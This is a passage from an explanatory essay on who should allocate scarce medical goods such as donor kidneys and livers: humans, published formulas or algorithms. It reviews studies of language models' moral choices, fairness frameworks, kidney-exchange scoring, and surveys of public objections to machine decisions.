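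Training had a larger effect. The researchers collected 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four open models on 30 of each person's decisions and tested them on the other 10. When a coin flip was an option, the most improved model, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 45% of decisions correctly to predicting 66%. None of the four models had expressed indecision before training, but afterwards they often did. More than 60% of their indecisive answers were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided. Some of this mismatch may be unavoidable, because the models saw descriptions of the patients but not of the person choosing.

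### A coin flip can be a firm decision

Newer models produced almost the reverse result in a different scenario. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, on which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients were identical except that one used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs. The doctor expected both to do equally well after a transplant. The models chose to decide randomly in 82.6% of trials, while 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history.

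The models randomised deliberately. They rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 compared with 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Five models also wrote out their reasoning. In 279 trials, a model judged the patient highly responsible and still chose randomly, and in 97% of these it acknowledged the responsibility but gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. Models with extended reasoning randomised 88% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the same models without it.

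The format of the question affected the share of random choices here. It fell to 64% when the researchers asked each question in isolation. In a test on five models, it was 79% with the option "decide randomly" and 59% with "decline to choose". Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the facts given about the patients. Models choose readily when patients differ in age or health, which the models treat as legitimate grounds, and randomise when patients differ only in blame. The newer study did not repeat the older pairs, so newer models might also behave differently on those.

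Together the studies suggest that hesitation is a poor measure of moral understanding. Someone who flips a coin may have firmly concluded that two people have equal claims. Human indecision is also ambiguous. If it tracked moral difficulty, one would expect it to cluster in the hard scenarios, but in *Who Gets the Kidney?* it was spread fairly evenly across the scenarios, most of which varied only one fact. Hosseini suggests that people may hesitate because they do not want to be the one who decides. That reluctance is understandable, but it does not help either patient.

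Hesitation is valuable when it leads to action, such as looking for a missing fact, getting a second opinion or deliberately choosing to draw lots. Otherwise it only delays the decision. If the hesitant human is also less accurate, the only remaining argument is that somebody ought to feel the weight of the choice, and Danaher considers that a burden worth relieving people of. A patient who never meets the decider will not know that anyone hesitated.

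Designers can get some of the benefit without having a human decide every case. *Who Gets the Kidney?* recommends systems in which a model can abstain and people can review the cases it leaves undecided. The British liver software has no category for close calls, and ranks one patient above another on even the smallest difference in score. A committee could define a margin within which two patients count as equal, and decide in advance whether a doctor or a lottery should choose between them.

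### Liver rankings and welfare claims

No patient speaks to anyone when the software ranks candidates for a liver. Adding a person would do little for individual justice. An unusual fact about patient A might justify moving A up the list, but fairness would then require someone to look for unusual facts about patient B and everyone else A overtakes. Nobody could interview the whole list each time a donor died. Role reversibility is also a weak reason for a human decision here, because mercy for one patient disadvantages another, and a stranger comparing files has little chance to show respect to anyone. Answerability does apply, mainly to the people who wrote the ranking rule and can change it.

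The arguments are stronger once the hospital receives the offer. The surgeon knows the patient, may have examined them recently, and has to decide only whether this liver suits them. The surgeon can also properly consider facts missing from the registry, and the patient can ask their own surgeon why the team refused an organ. But a 45-minute limit leaves time for a phone call but not for long reflection.

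An official deciding a welfare claim is better able to do the things the four arguments depend on. The claimant can attend a hearing or write a letter, and can supply a fact missing from the data. Claimants are not ranked against each other, so reading the rule generously for one does not take the payment from any particular other claimant. The official has days or weeks to request a document or reconsider, and can explain the decision to the claimant afterwards.

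Emergency triage falls between the two, because the nurse has little time but can see the patients and talk to them.

Even in welfare, the case for a human decision is stronger for some claims than for others. When nobody disputes the facts and the rule plainly covers them, an official has nothing unusual to notice and little to explain. In difficult cases, an official with only a few minutes for each file could not properly notice what is unusual or explain the decision. The arguments strongly support a hearing for claimants who have something to add or contest, with an official who has time to listen and power to change the result. They give much less support to having the same officials decide every claim quickly.

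## The case for human control of the rules and appeals

If officials hear only contested claims, an algorithm makes most case decisions, but people still have to decide what it should prioritize. On this view, people choose and publish the goals and weights, hear appeals and audit the results. Like Huq, its supporters rely on audits, but they keep the individual appeals that he distrusts. In the liver example, a public body would have to defend a rule that puts patient B, who would gain three years, ahead of the sicker patient A, but nobody would compare the two by name. Supporters can also point to the weak record of people who check algorithms case by case.

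### How much to provide, and who gets it

In their 1978 book *Tragic Choices*, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt distinguished the first-order decision of how much of a good a society provides from the second-order decision of who gets it. In Seattle, the first-order decision was how many dialysis machines to pay for, and the committee of seven decided who got treated. When the shortage ended, the committee had nothing left to decide. A ranking algorithm works only on the second-order decision, so even an excellent one doesn't address why there are so few machines.

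Calabresi and Bobbitt expected technical progress to produce more of these choices because new goods bring new scarcities, according to the Kirkus review of *Tragic Choices* (1978). They compared markets, political bodies, lotteries and custom as ways of choosing, and found that each conflicts with something people value. Markets favour the rich, for example, and lotteries ignore need. Their main claim is that societies change methods to avoid seeing what they sacrifice, dropping one when its victims become too visible and adopting another whose victims they have not yet noticed.

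Hoffmaster and Hooker (2013), in *Tragic Choices and Moral Compromise*, apply this to kidney allocation in the United States. The existing policy put equality first by allocating kidneys first come, first served, and a committee had spent almost a decade trying to get more years of use from them. Hoffmaster and Hooker think the committee's talk of "balancing" the two values was too vague to help. They recommend compromise both within each policy and over time, with later policies favouring the value that earlier ones neglected. Changing methods can therefore be reasonable, provided people admit what each change gives up.

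Hackney (2014) retells a story by Calabresi in which an evil deity offers society a gift that will make life more enjoyable, in return for the horrible deaths of 1,000 people a year, chosen at random. Calabresi used the story to illustrate people's reluctance to admit that societies trade lives for other benefits, as they do with cars.

### Verdicts without reasons

A jury can make such choices without revealing its reasons. *Jury Voting Paradoxes*, a law review article, describes the general verdict used in most criminal trials, in which jurors find the facts and apply the law in private, then announce only which side won. Suppose a jury-like body gives a kidney to the younger of two patients. An observer cannot tell whether it chose that patient for being younger, having children, or making a good impression. If it chooses the older of two patients the following week, nobody can show that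 it has been inconsistent. A researcher with hundreds of these decisions might estimate how much age counted, but only after the kidneys had been allocated.

People can see the trade-off in a published rule before anyone applies it. For example, a rule might give 2 points for each year of life a patient would gain and 1 point for each year spent waiting. A patient who would gain five years and has waited one would score 11, while a second patient who would gain three years and has waited four would score 10. The second patient can see that the rule values a year of life as much as two years of waiting, and can ask why. If waiting also earned 2 points a year, the second patient would win by 14 to 12.

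Calabresi saw some value in concealment. The Cato Institute quotes his view that accident law puts prices on lives, but avoids the moral cost of doing so "obviously and directly". An open price on a life offends people, and a body that gives no reasons spares them that offence. But the patients who lose out cannot object to a weight that nobody has stated. Concealment is also harder to defend with software than with a jury. Jurors may never have agreed on a weight for age, but a fixed formula contains an exact one, so an agency that keeps it secret is withholding from patients a number that its staff know.

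### Accountability for reasonableness

A fair process needs more than published rules. The best-known account of what else it needs is accountability for reasonableness, developed by the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels (2000) notes that some countries had asked national commissions to write principles for rationing health care, but critics found the results too general and unclear to use. Reasonable people continued to disagree about how much priority to give the worst-off, and about when benefits to many people outweigh a benefit to one. Daniels argues that people who disagree on principles can still agree on a fair way of deciding.

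Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions for a decision process. The grounds for decisions must be public (publicity). Decisions must rest on reasons that the people affected can agree are relevant (relevance). New evidence and arguments must be able to change decisions (revision and appeal), and someone must ensure that the other three conditions are met (enforcement). Their ideas influenced NICE, the British body that judges which treatments the health service should fund. The conditions can also be applied to a formula that ranks patients for organs.

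**Publicity** applies to the reasons for a rule as well as its numbers. NHS Blood and Transplant publishes the liver rule, including the 10% chance that an offer goes to the list of patients with rarer conditions. One of those patients could fairly ask why it is 10% and not 15%. *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (2025) argues that rules mixing urgency with other factors are often "not clearly justified", even though anyone can look them up. A checklist in *Priority setting*, a framework for judging such processes, includes giving reasons in non-technical language, which a table of statistical coefficients would not do.

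**Relevance** is easy to judge at the extremes. Blood sodium belongs in the liver formula because it helps to predict survival, while net worth, which the Seattle committee considered, is irrelevant. It is much harder to judge whether a patient's drinking is relevant. Hu and Primc (2023), in *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker in allocation*, describe a long dispute over patients whose drinking damaged their livers, and a proposed compromise that would use responsibility only to break ties between otherwise equal candidates. According to *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, asking for reasons that fair-minded people accept narrows a controversy without eliminating it. It also matters who is asked. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities of a wait time management* describes an Ontario programme on waiting times that left the public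 out of its decisions, so nobody could know whether the public would have found the experts' reasons relevant.

The chance to appeal may make a process easier to accept, but an appeal cannot recover a liver after it has been transplanted. Patients therefore need a chance to correct their records and request an exception while they are still waiting. A complaint after the transplant can only improve the rule for later patients. An agency needs separate procedures for these two kinds of challenge and a record of how it answered each.

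Enforcement requires someone to check the software's behavior as well as the written policy. The published policy would not have revealed the untested change to the British liver software in 2019. An auditor could test each new version on old cases, compare predicted survival with actual survival, and check whether the software unintentionally disadvantages any group of patients. The auditor should be independent, since the people who wrote a formula have an interest in defending it.

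Public trust is a poor substitute for these checks. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* (2022) examined the Israeli committee that advises on public funding for health technologies. The committee had stable support, partly because people saw it as transparent, but no law required it to publish its decisions or reasons, so a later committee could legally become secretive. There is also limited evidence that the four conditions achieve what Daniels and Sabin hope for. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a 2015 plan to audit local health commissioners in England, treated this as an open question.

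The conditions also do not settle the weights. Badano (2017) objects in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* that Daniels relies on intuition to settle conflicts between values, which lets custom and vested interests influence the result. A committee could satisfy all four conditions and still choose the weights that its most confident members found natural. One remedy is to collect many people's intuitions systematically and publish the method used to turn them into weights.

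### From public choices to a kidney-matching algorithm

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. Kidney exchanges serve patients whose willing living donor has an incompatible kidney. Two patient-donor pairs can swap if each donor matches the other pair's patient. Longer cycles are possible but rarely involve more than four pairs, because hospitals perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Finding the best combination of swaps in a large pool is too hard to do by hand, so several countries use algorithms. Committees often set the priorities for these algorithms ad hoc.

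The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online to name four facts about patients that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Age was the most common suggestion, with 80 mentions for and 10 against, although the instructions had used it as an example. Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 for and 5 against, and other aspects of health had 44 for and 9 against. The researchers kept these three and left out dependants, which came fourth with 18 for and 5 against.

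They gave each of these facts two possible values, which made eight imaginary patients and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people each chose which patient in every pair should get a single kidney, making 8,092 choices in all. *Who Gets the Kidney?* later compared language models' choices with theirs.

The next step turned the choices into scores. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that treats each choice as a contest between two players:

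probability of choosing patient 1 over patient 2 = score 1 ÷ (score 1 + score 2)

The computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest score to 1.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
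| 30 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The model predicts that about 60% of people (0.103 ÷ (0.103 + 0.070)) choosing between the third and fourth patients would pick the young heavy drinker over the old light drinker. The ranking does not show this division.

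The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney that day, ignoring the scores. It then picks the combination with the highest total score from those that reach this number, so the scores can never reduce the number of matches that day. For example, if one pair could swap with either of two others, the algorithm uses the scores to choose between them.

Freedman and colleagues compared the adapted algorithm with the ordinary one in 20 simulations of five years each. Both matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The ordinary algorithm treated the eight types of patient about equally, while the adapted one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the difference between the algorithms was in pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

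The order of the eight patients mattered far more than their exact scores. When the researchers kept the order but replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993, the results barely changed. This is encouraging for public participation because the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed could not put numbers on their priorities, and in this case ranking the patients was nearly enough.

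But the finding depends on using the scores only to break ties. If an algorithm could give up one transplant for a higher total score, it would save the top patient alone (1.000) rather than the second and third together (0.236 + 0.103 = 0.339) under the original scores, but would save the two under the nearly equal scores. Freedman and colleagues refused to use their scores this way because they had never asked anyone to weigh one patient against two. A liver formula that combines several considerations into one number would need better evidence about the size of the weights than a tie-breaking rule does.

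They do not recommend using these scores. A real scheme would need to consider more than two ages, draw on expert advice about matters such as the outlook after skin cancer, and give patients, donors and hospital staff a say. Like a jury, the 289 people surveyed made choices without giving reasons. Their answers can show which weights the public would find natural, but to meet the relevance condition, someone would still have to argue that five drinks a day is a good reason to lose a kidney.

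### When the public disagrees

A different survey might produce a different order. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a 2016 survey about newborn babies, most people chose to treat the baby with the better outlook. In *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, a 2021 survey in Jordan, respondents preferred to treat the sickest first in all three scenarios. Individuals also change their minds, as Keswani and colleagues saw participants do during an interview.

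Leaving the decision to individual professionals would not resolve disagreement about priorities. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) describes a doctor with one free appointment and two patients, a 58-year-old with brittle bones and high cholesterol and a 72-year-old with diabetes. Doctors often disagree about such choices because they weigh urgency, total benefit and cost differently. If each doctor decides alone, a patient's chances depend on which doctor is on duty.

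A public body can handle disagreement about weights more openly by running the formula with several plausible sets of them. If the patients' order stays the same under every set, the dispute makes no practical difference. If some patients change places, the body can treat them as equal and draw lots. Two thirds of respondents in the newborn survey wanted to toss a coin between a baby expected to live 40 years and one expected to live 41. But when opinion is deeply split on how to weigh a fact such as drinking, no average will satisfy both sides, and elected or appointed people have to decide and take the criticism.

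### Who can challenge a formula

Few patients could find a fault in a survival model, but a patient can check whether the record has the right age, diagnosis and test results, while patient groups, doctors and researchers examine the model's weights on everyone's behalf. That only works if those groups have access to the data and a real say in the process. Daniels cites a study of committees on new treatments, in which the single lay member of the heart committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee.

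Simpler rules are easier to challenge, but they can be cruder. American kidney policy gives priority to children below a strict age limit. Engen and Barletta (2026), in *Reconsidering Age Boundaries in Kidney Transplant Allocation*, call the limit transparent, consistent and feasible. But they explain that a sliding scale could do more for the youngest children, whom dialysis harms most, and for young adults whose disease began in childhood. A body that chooses the strict limit because people can understand it may give up some benefit to patients.

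Huq's objection that appeals favour people with money and education is harder to answer. CBHD's *Suffer Not the Little Ones?* describes Sarah Murnaghan, a child who needed new lungs when American policy limited patients under twelve to donors of their own age group. Her parents went to court, a judge suspended the rule for her, and she received a transplant. The transplant network added an exception to the policy. Other families with equally sick children may not have known that they could sue.

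John and Millum (2020) argue in *First Come, First Served?* that people have a duty not to jump a queue that is fair enough, since everyone else has accepted the same restraint. That duty is weaker if the rule is unfair, as Sarah's parents believed it was. The best reply to Huq is to treat a successful appeal as evidence about the rule. If the age limit was wrong for one child, the network should look for every child in the same position, including those whose parents never complained. Auditors can also review a random sample of refusals to find mistakes that no one appealed. These measures reduce the advantage of articulate families but do not remove it, because the first family to complain is still heard first.

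### Gaming a published rule

Once doctors know what earns points, some may change how they treat patients to raise their scores. If a score rewards hospital stays, a doctor can admit a patient to move them up the list, which pushes down another patient who is just as ill as before.

Keeping an allocation rule secret offers little protection, because people act on their guesses about it. John and Millum imagine a government that will announce by the end of the week how it will distribute a scarce flu drug. Frightened people start queuing at once, in case the rule is first come, first served. If an organ allocation formula were secret, experienced transplant centres would probably work out much of it from the offers they received, giving their patients an advantage over those at newer centres.

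A better protection is to prefer facts that are hard to manipulate and easy to check. A laboratory can repeat a blood test, but an auditor will struggle to prove that a hospital admission was unnecessary. However, some facts that doctors can influence also predict survival well. Dropping them makes the ranking less accurate, so a rule that nobody can game may save fewer lives than one that a few people game.

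## Taboo trade-offs and public objections to machine allocation

An agency that publishes its allocation rule will hear objections, and it needs to know what people are objecting to. Some may object to a machine applying the rule. Others may object to the rule weighing things they think nobody should weigh, such as a life against a sum of money, or may simply find the method unfamiliar. Having a committee apply the same weights by hand would satisfy people who object to the machine, but not those who object to the weights. Objections to novelty should fade as people get used to the system.

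### A liver for Johnny

A sacred value is one that a community treats as beyond comparison with money or convenience, and human life is the usual example. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) argues that people object even to thinking about trading such values away. Shoppers compare apples and oranges without shame, even though the comparison is hard, but someone who seriously considers what price they would take for a friendship is already a worse friend. A choice that weighs a sacred value against an ordinary one is a taboo trade-off, while a choice between two sacred values, such as one life or another, is a tragic trade-off.

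This led to the prediction that observers would admire someone for thinking a long time about a tragic trade-off but condemn someone for thinking a long time about a taboo one, even if that person ended up protecting the sacred value.

In their second experiment, Tetlock and colleagues tested the prediction on 228 people with a story about Robert, a hospital director. In half of the versions, Robert had only one liver and had to choose between Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a transplant, and an equally sick six-year-old. In the other half, he had to choose between saving Johnny and spending the $1,000,000 that the transplant would cost on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. The versions also differed in whether Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and made it only after long thought, and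 in whether he saved Johnny. Each participant read one of the eight versions.

Participants judged the decision on seven-point scales, for example from moral to immoral, and reported how disgusted they felt. The researchers combined these answers into a score for moral outrage.

| Robert's choice | Outrage after a quick, easy decision | Outrage after a long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life or $1,000,000 for the hospital | 3.23 | 4.48 |
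| Johnny's life or another boy's life | 4.37 | 3.18 |

When the alternative was money, Robert's choice also strongly affected outrage, which averaged 5.41 when he kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. When the alternative was another boy, outrage was nearly the same whichever boy he saved (3.72 for Johnny, 3.81 for the other). Across the experiment, outrage was lowest (1.51) when Robert immediately chose Johnny over the money, and highest (5.71) when he thought for a long time and kept the money. Participants were also most willing to punish Robert in the latter case, by removing him from his job or ending a friendship with him. Choosing Johnny over the money after long thought drew more outrage than choosing him immediately, although Johnny lived in both stories.

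Participants who read about the money were more willing to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation than those who read about the two boys (4.88 compared with 4.06). Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, in which people reaffirm a value after it has been threatened. They also accept a simpler explanation, that the story convinced readers that very ill people needed more help.

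The story always paired speed with ease, so the experiment cannot show whether people reacted to how quickly the director decided or to how easy the director found the decision. It also involved no machine. People were outraged at a human for putting a price on a child's life, so replacing software with a human would not remove that objection.

Communities disagree about which trade-offs are taboo. For their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994, and classed 90 of them as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food or a lawyer's services, and nine that the law forbade or restricted, including organs for transplant, votes and the right to adopt an orphan. The forbidden or restricted purchases caused far more outrage on average (4.48 compared with 2.68),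 but they hardly bothered the libertarians. Liberals were more offended than conservatives by paying for doctors and lawyers. With only 12 libertarians and 14 socialists, the exact differences are uncertain, but they are large enough to show that a hospital cannot assume everyone will react to a price in the same way.

### Where money enters an allocation formula

Choosing between a sicker patient and one who would gain more years is a tragic trade-off, since the British benefit score does not include money. The second experiment suggests that people would tolerate either ranking as long as they believed someone had thought hard about it.

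A cost limit can turn the same decision into a taboo trade-off. Suppose the software deducted a point for every £10,000 that a patient's care would cost above the average, and B fell behind A because B would need a long stay in intensive care. B's family would learn that B had lost the liver because of money. The Seattle dialysis centre put patients in a similar position by requiring them to guarantee payment.

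No health system can ignore cost, because someone has to decide how many transplants to pay for. Unlike that decision, a cost term in the ranking formula puts a price on each patient on the list. A government might therefore provoke less outrage by capping the total budget than by letting software compare patients' costs, even if the same number of people died.

The $1,000,000 in Robert's story could have helped other patients, but participants read about spending it on equipment and salaries. If they had read that it would pay for operations on two other children, they would have faced a tragic trade-off. An agency with a cost limit can fairly point to the patients its savings will treat, if it knows who they are. If the savings go elsewhere, giving the same explanation hides the trade-off from people entitled to object to it.

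Software has the further disadvantage of ranking patients almost instantly, so to an observer it may resemble the Robert who found the choice between two boys easy. Language models can give the same impression, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* criticises them for unwarranted confidence where no answer is clearly right. The people who write a fixed formula, such as the British liver score, do the long deliberation beforehand. Telling patients about this work might make a tragic choice more acceptable. It could make a cost limit less acceptable, because people would learn that a committee had spent months putting a price on lives. Tetlock and colleagues did not test either message.

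### Objections to maximising

Robert's critics objected to what he weighed, but people may also object to how a decision is made, whatever factors it weighs. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, suggest that people expect algorithms to maximise, and dislike maximising in moral matters. Maximising here means picking an outcome in advance and then always choosing the option that should produce the most of it. A route planner does this when it looks for the shortest travel time, and people don't generally mind. In moral matters, people tend to adjust their aims to the details of the case, while a maximiser keeps the same aim. A maximiser will also break a rule such as "do no harm" whenever breaking it produces a better total.

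Dietvorst and Bartels tested the idea in five preregistered online studies. In Study 1, 707 people read about one of seven decisions that a health insurer makes, from whom to send advertisements to whether to pay for a prescribed medicine. They rated how much an employee and an algorithm would each weigh measurable costs and benefits, try to maximise concrete outcomes, and rely only on data. They rated the algorithm higher for all seven decisions, by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. The gap was about the same for the trivial decision about advertisements as for the serious one about medicines.

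In Study 2, another 706 people imagined being customers of an insurer that was considering an algorithm for one of these decisions. They rated how likely they would be to switch insurers and how strongly the decision involved their sense of right and wrong (moral conviction). Advertisements scored 1.81 for switching and 2.26 for moral conviction, while cover for medicines scored 3.38 and 3.63. People who thought it unacceptable for the insurer to maximise were also more likely to say they would leave. Views on maximising accounted for part of the link between moral conviction and switching. Study 2 was correlational, so it could not show that disliking maximisation caused people to reject the algorithm.

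Studies 3a and 3b, with 201 and 405 people, dealt more directly with allocation. Participants considered six goods that would each go to one of two groups: store coupons, an advertising flyer, a greeting at a shop door, the last table at a restaurant, early repair of a power cut, and rescue by helicopter from a flood. The groups differed in age, size and share of women. After making some of the choices themselves, participants rated whether they would prefer a person or an algorithm to decide in real life, from 1 (only the person) to 7 (only the algorithm). The researchers told them both were equally accurate.

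Preferences for the good that aroused the least moral conviction averaged 4.41 and 4.51 in the two studies, slightly on the algorithm's side of the midpoint. Preferences for the good that aroused the most averaged 3.09 and 3.18, a moderate preference for a human, less than a point from the midpoint. In Study 3b, moral conviction also predicted preferences better than the importance of the decision did. This weakens the explanation that people simply want a human whenever the stakes are high.

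Study 4 best separates the effect of using a machine from the effect of maximising. Its 1,605 participants read that the employee who decided which medicines to cover had been promoted, and that either a new employee or a new algorithm would take over. Some also read that the replacement would learn to maximise measurable outcomes, weighing only costs and benefits from data. On the five-point switching scale, the new employee scored 2.10 without this description and 2.66 with it. The algorithm scored 2.91 without it and 3.08 with it.

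The instruction therefore hurt people's view of the human more than their view of the algorithm, as one would expect if people already assume that algorithms maximise. It also roughly halved the gap between the two, from 0.81 to 0.42. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people expect an employee to keep respecting moral rules even after such training. If so, the remaining gap may come from the same dislike of maximising. It could equally come from an objection to the machine itself, and Study 4 gives no way to tell which. Change alone cannot explain the gap, since both versions involved a newcomer, although an algorithm may still seem a more unusual replacement than another employee.

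An insurer is also an awkward test case because customers may reasonably suspect it of maximising profit, which would make refusing a medicine similar to Robert keeping the million dollars. People might object less to a public body that maximises years of life. Dietvorst and Bartels expect some objection even when the goal is worthy, but Studies 1, 2 and 4 all used the insurer.

### Machines without minds

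*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) offers another explanation, based on research into how people perceive minds. People judge others on agency, the capacity to think, plan and act on intentions, and on experience, the capacity to feel things like pain and fear. If moral decisions seem to require both, people will reject a machine that appears to have little agency and no experience.

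In most of the studies, participants read about a human or a machine and rated on a five-point scale how permissible it was for that decision-maker to decide.

| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole for prisoners | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
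| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Average of a good and a bad outcome | 3.53 | 1.90 |

A good outcome made both the machine and the human more acceptable as decision-makers. In the missile study, which compared good and bad outcomes directly, success did not reliably narrow the gap in acceptability between them. Even when participants knew that the child had recovered, they still thought a computer should not have made the decision, so they were objecting to more than the risk of a bad result.

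As expected, participants attributed less mind to machines than to people. In the parole study, a committee scored 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience, while a supercomputer called CompNet scored 2.73 and 1.20. These differences statistically accounted for much of the reason participants found machine decisions less permissible. But people who already disliked the idea of a machine granting parole may also have rated its mind lower. Bigman and Gray tried to test the cause directly by giving a medical computer an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions. Its experience score rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could be due to chance. They suspect that an emotional machine unnerved people. An experience score of 1.95 out of 5 may also have been too low to make a difference.

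People were much happier with a machine as an adviser than as the decision-maker. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor after a recommendation from the computer, which leaves the final say with a human. Bigman and Gray treat this small study as relatively inconclusive. They asked only who should decide and gave no information about how well each arrangement worked.

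In one version of their last study, 201 people had to choose between the doctor and the computer. Only 7% chose the computer when both succeeded 75% of the time, but 72% chose it when it succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%. In the other version, each participant rated only the doctor or only the computer. The computer scored 2.49 and the doctor 2.94, and a success rate of 95% instead of 75% made no reliable difference to either score.

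Everyone in the second version had read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, so they could compare the algorithm with a doctor, but they did not have to choose between them. In the first version, choosing the doctor meant accepting 20 more bad results in every 100 decisions, and most people would not. People's opinions of an algorithm judged on its own are therefore a poor guide to what they would choose if they could see how much worse the outcomes would be with a human in charge.

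### Surveys about who should allocate

Surveys of attitudes toward algorithmic decisions appear to contradict each other. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in six countries and found that a strong majority in each preferred human decisions. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) reported that a nationally representative sample of American parents thought algorithms fairer than the usual ways of allocating tutoring in schools.

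Other surveys fall between these two results. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, studied the order in which patients get care. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked 172 people in Britain about allocating donor livers. *Ruled by robots* (2024) is about redistributing earnings. Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, used a large set of consumer surveys about decisions with varying stakes.

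| Survey | What was at stake | Alternative to the algorithm | Information or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues | Ten decisions, mostly with serious risks | A human | None, the human's expertise, the algorithm's data, or both | Strong majority for the human |
| Johnson and Zhang | School tutoring | Counsellors, parents' requests, fixed rules or a lottery | Fairness, then news of bias in the algorithm | Algorithm rated fairer, until many of its supporters learned of the bias |
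| Rolison and colleagues | Priority for healthcare | Human staff | How well each performed on several qualities | Better performance reversed the preference for humans |
| Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues | Donor livers | No direct choice | Whether AI was acceptable | 69.2% found it acceptable |
| *Ruled by robots* | Redistribution of earnings | A human | Choice of decision-maker, then a rating of the decision | Over 60% chose the algorithm, but people rated human decisions more favourably |
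| Bambauer and Risch | Decisions affecting consumers' own welfare | A human | Differences in accuracy, speed, cost and use of private data | Algorithm preferred in a range of scenarios |

### Why the surveys disagree

Some of the conflict arises because the surveys asked different questions. Someone can find AI acceptable for allocating livers and still prefer a surgeon, so the 69.2% in the British survey is compatible with a majority preferring humans in other surveys. *Ruled by robots* found a further difference between choosing a method and approving of its decisions. Most participants chose an algorithm to divide the money, yet participants viewed human decisions more favourably. People may choose a method because they expect it to be impartial, then judge the result by how they fared or by whether anyone considered what they deserved.

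Public support for an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Most surveys compare an algorithm with a human decision-maker, whom respondents may imagine as experienced and attentive. Johnson and Zhang instead compared it with four methods that schools use. The algorithm had its largest advantage over lotteries, which many parents disliked because a lottery ignores need. A survey comparing algorithms with skilled professionals would therefore mislead an agency choosing between an algorithm and a lottery. But parents on average also rated the algorithm above school counsellors, so weak alternatives cannot fully explain its support.

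The good being allocated probably explains some of the rest. A child who misses out on tutoring loses something important, but the ten decisions Kaiser and colleagues used typically involved serious risks. Across the six goods in Dietvorst and Bartels' studies, preferences likewise shifted towards humans as moral conviction rose. Tutoring may also provoke less outrage because a school choosing between pupils is comparing their needs, and no one has to put a price on a life.

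Rolison and colleagues asked 50 people, then 800, to describe the qualities of computer programs and human staff who prioritise patients. People credited human staff with agency and emotional experience, and thought programs were better able to avoid bias and error. In later studies with 371, 181 and 378 participants, information that the program performed better was enough to reverse the preference for humans, especially when the advantage was in a quality that people associate with programs. This fits Bigman and Gray's direct comparison, and it suggests that many people value a human decision-maker but would accept a machine that is clearly better.

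Describing the data an algorithm uses can also help. *Do people like algorithms?* reports that this had a significant effect on a large share of the people surveyed, whether or not they also heard something positive about the human. This is some evidence that unfamiliarity causes part of the resistance, since a short description is unlikely to change anyone's moral principles. But at least a third of people in these groups had a clear preference that brief information did not affect. Some of them preferred the algorithm, so this share does not measure opposition to it.

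Learning about an algorithm's faults has the opposite effect. Johnson and Zhang told parents about one way the tutoring algorithm was biased against disadvantaged students. Most parents who had rated the algorithm as fairer then opposed its use. Opposition was strongest among parents with low incomes or less education, whose children the bias would hurt most. But parents were told only about the algorithm's bias, and they might have turned against counsellors too if they had read equally specific evidence of counsellors' bias. An agency that wants to know which method people prefer would have to tell them the known faults of each.

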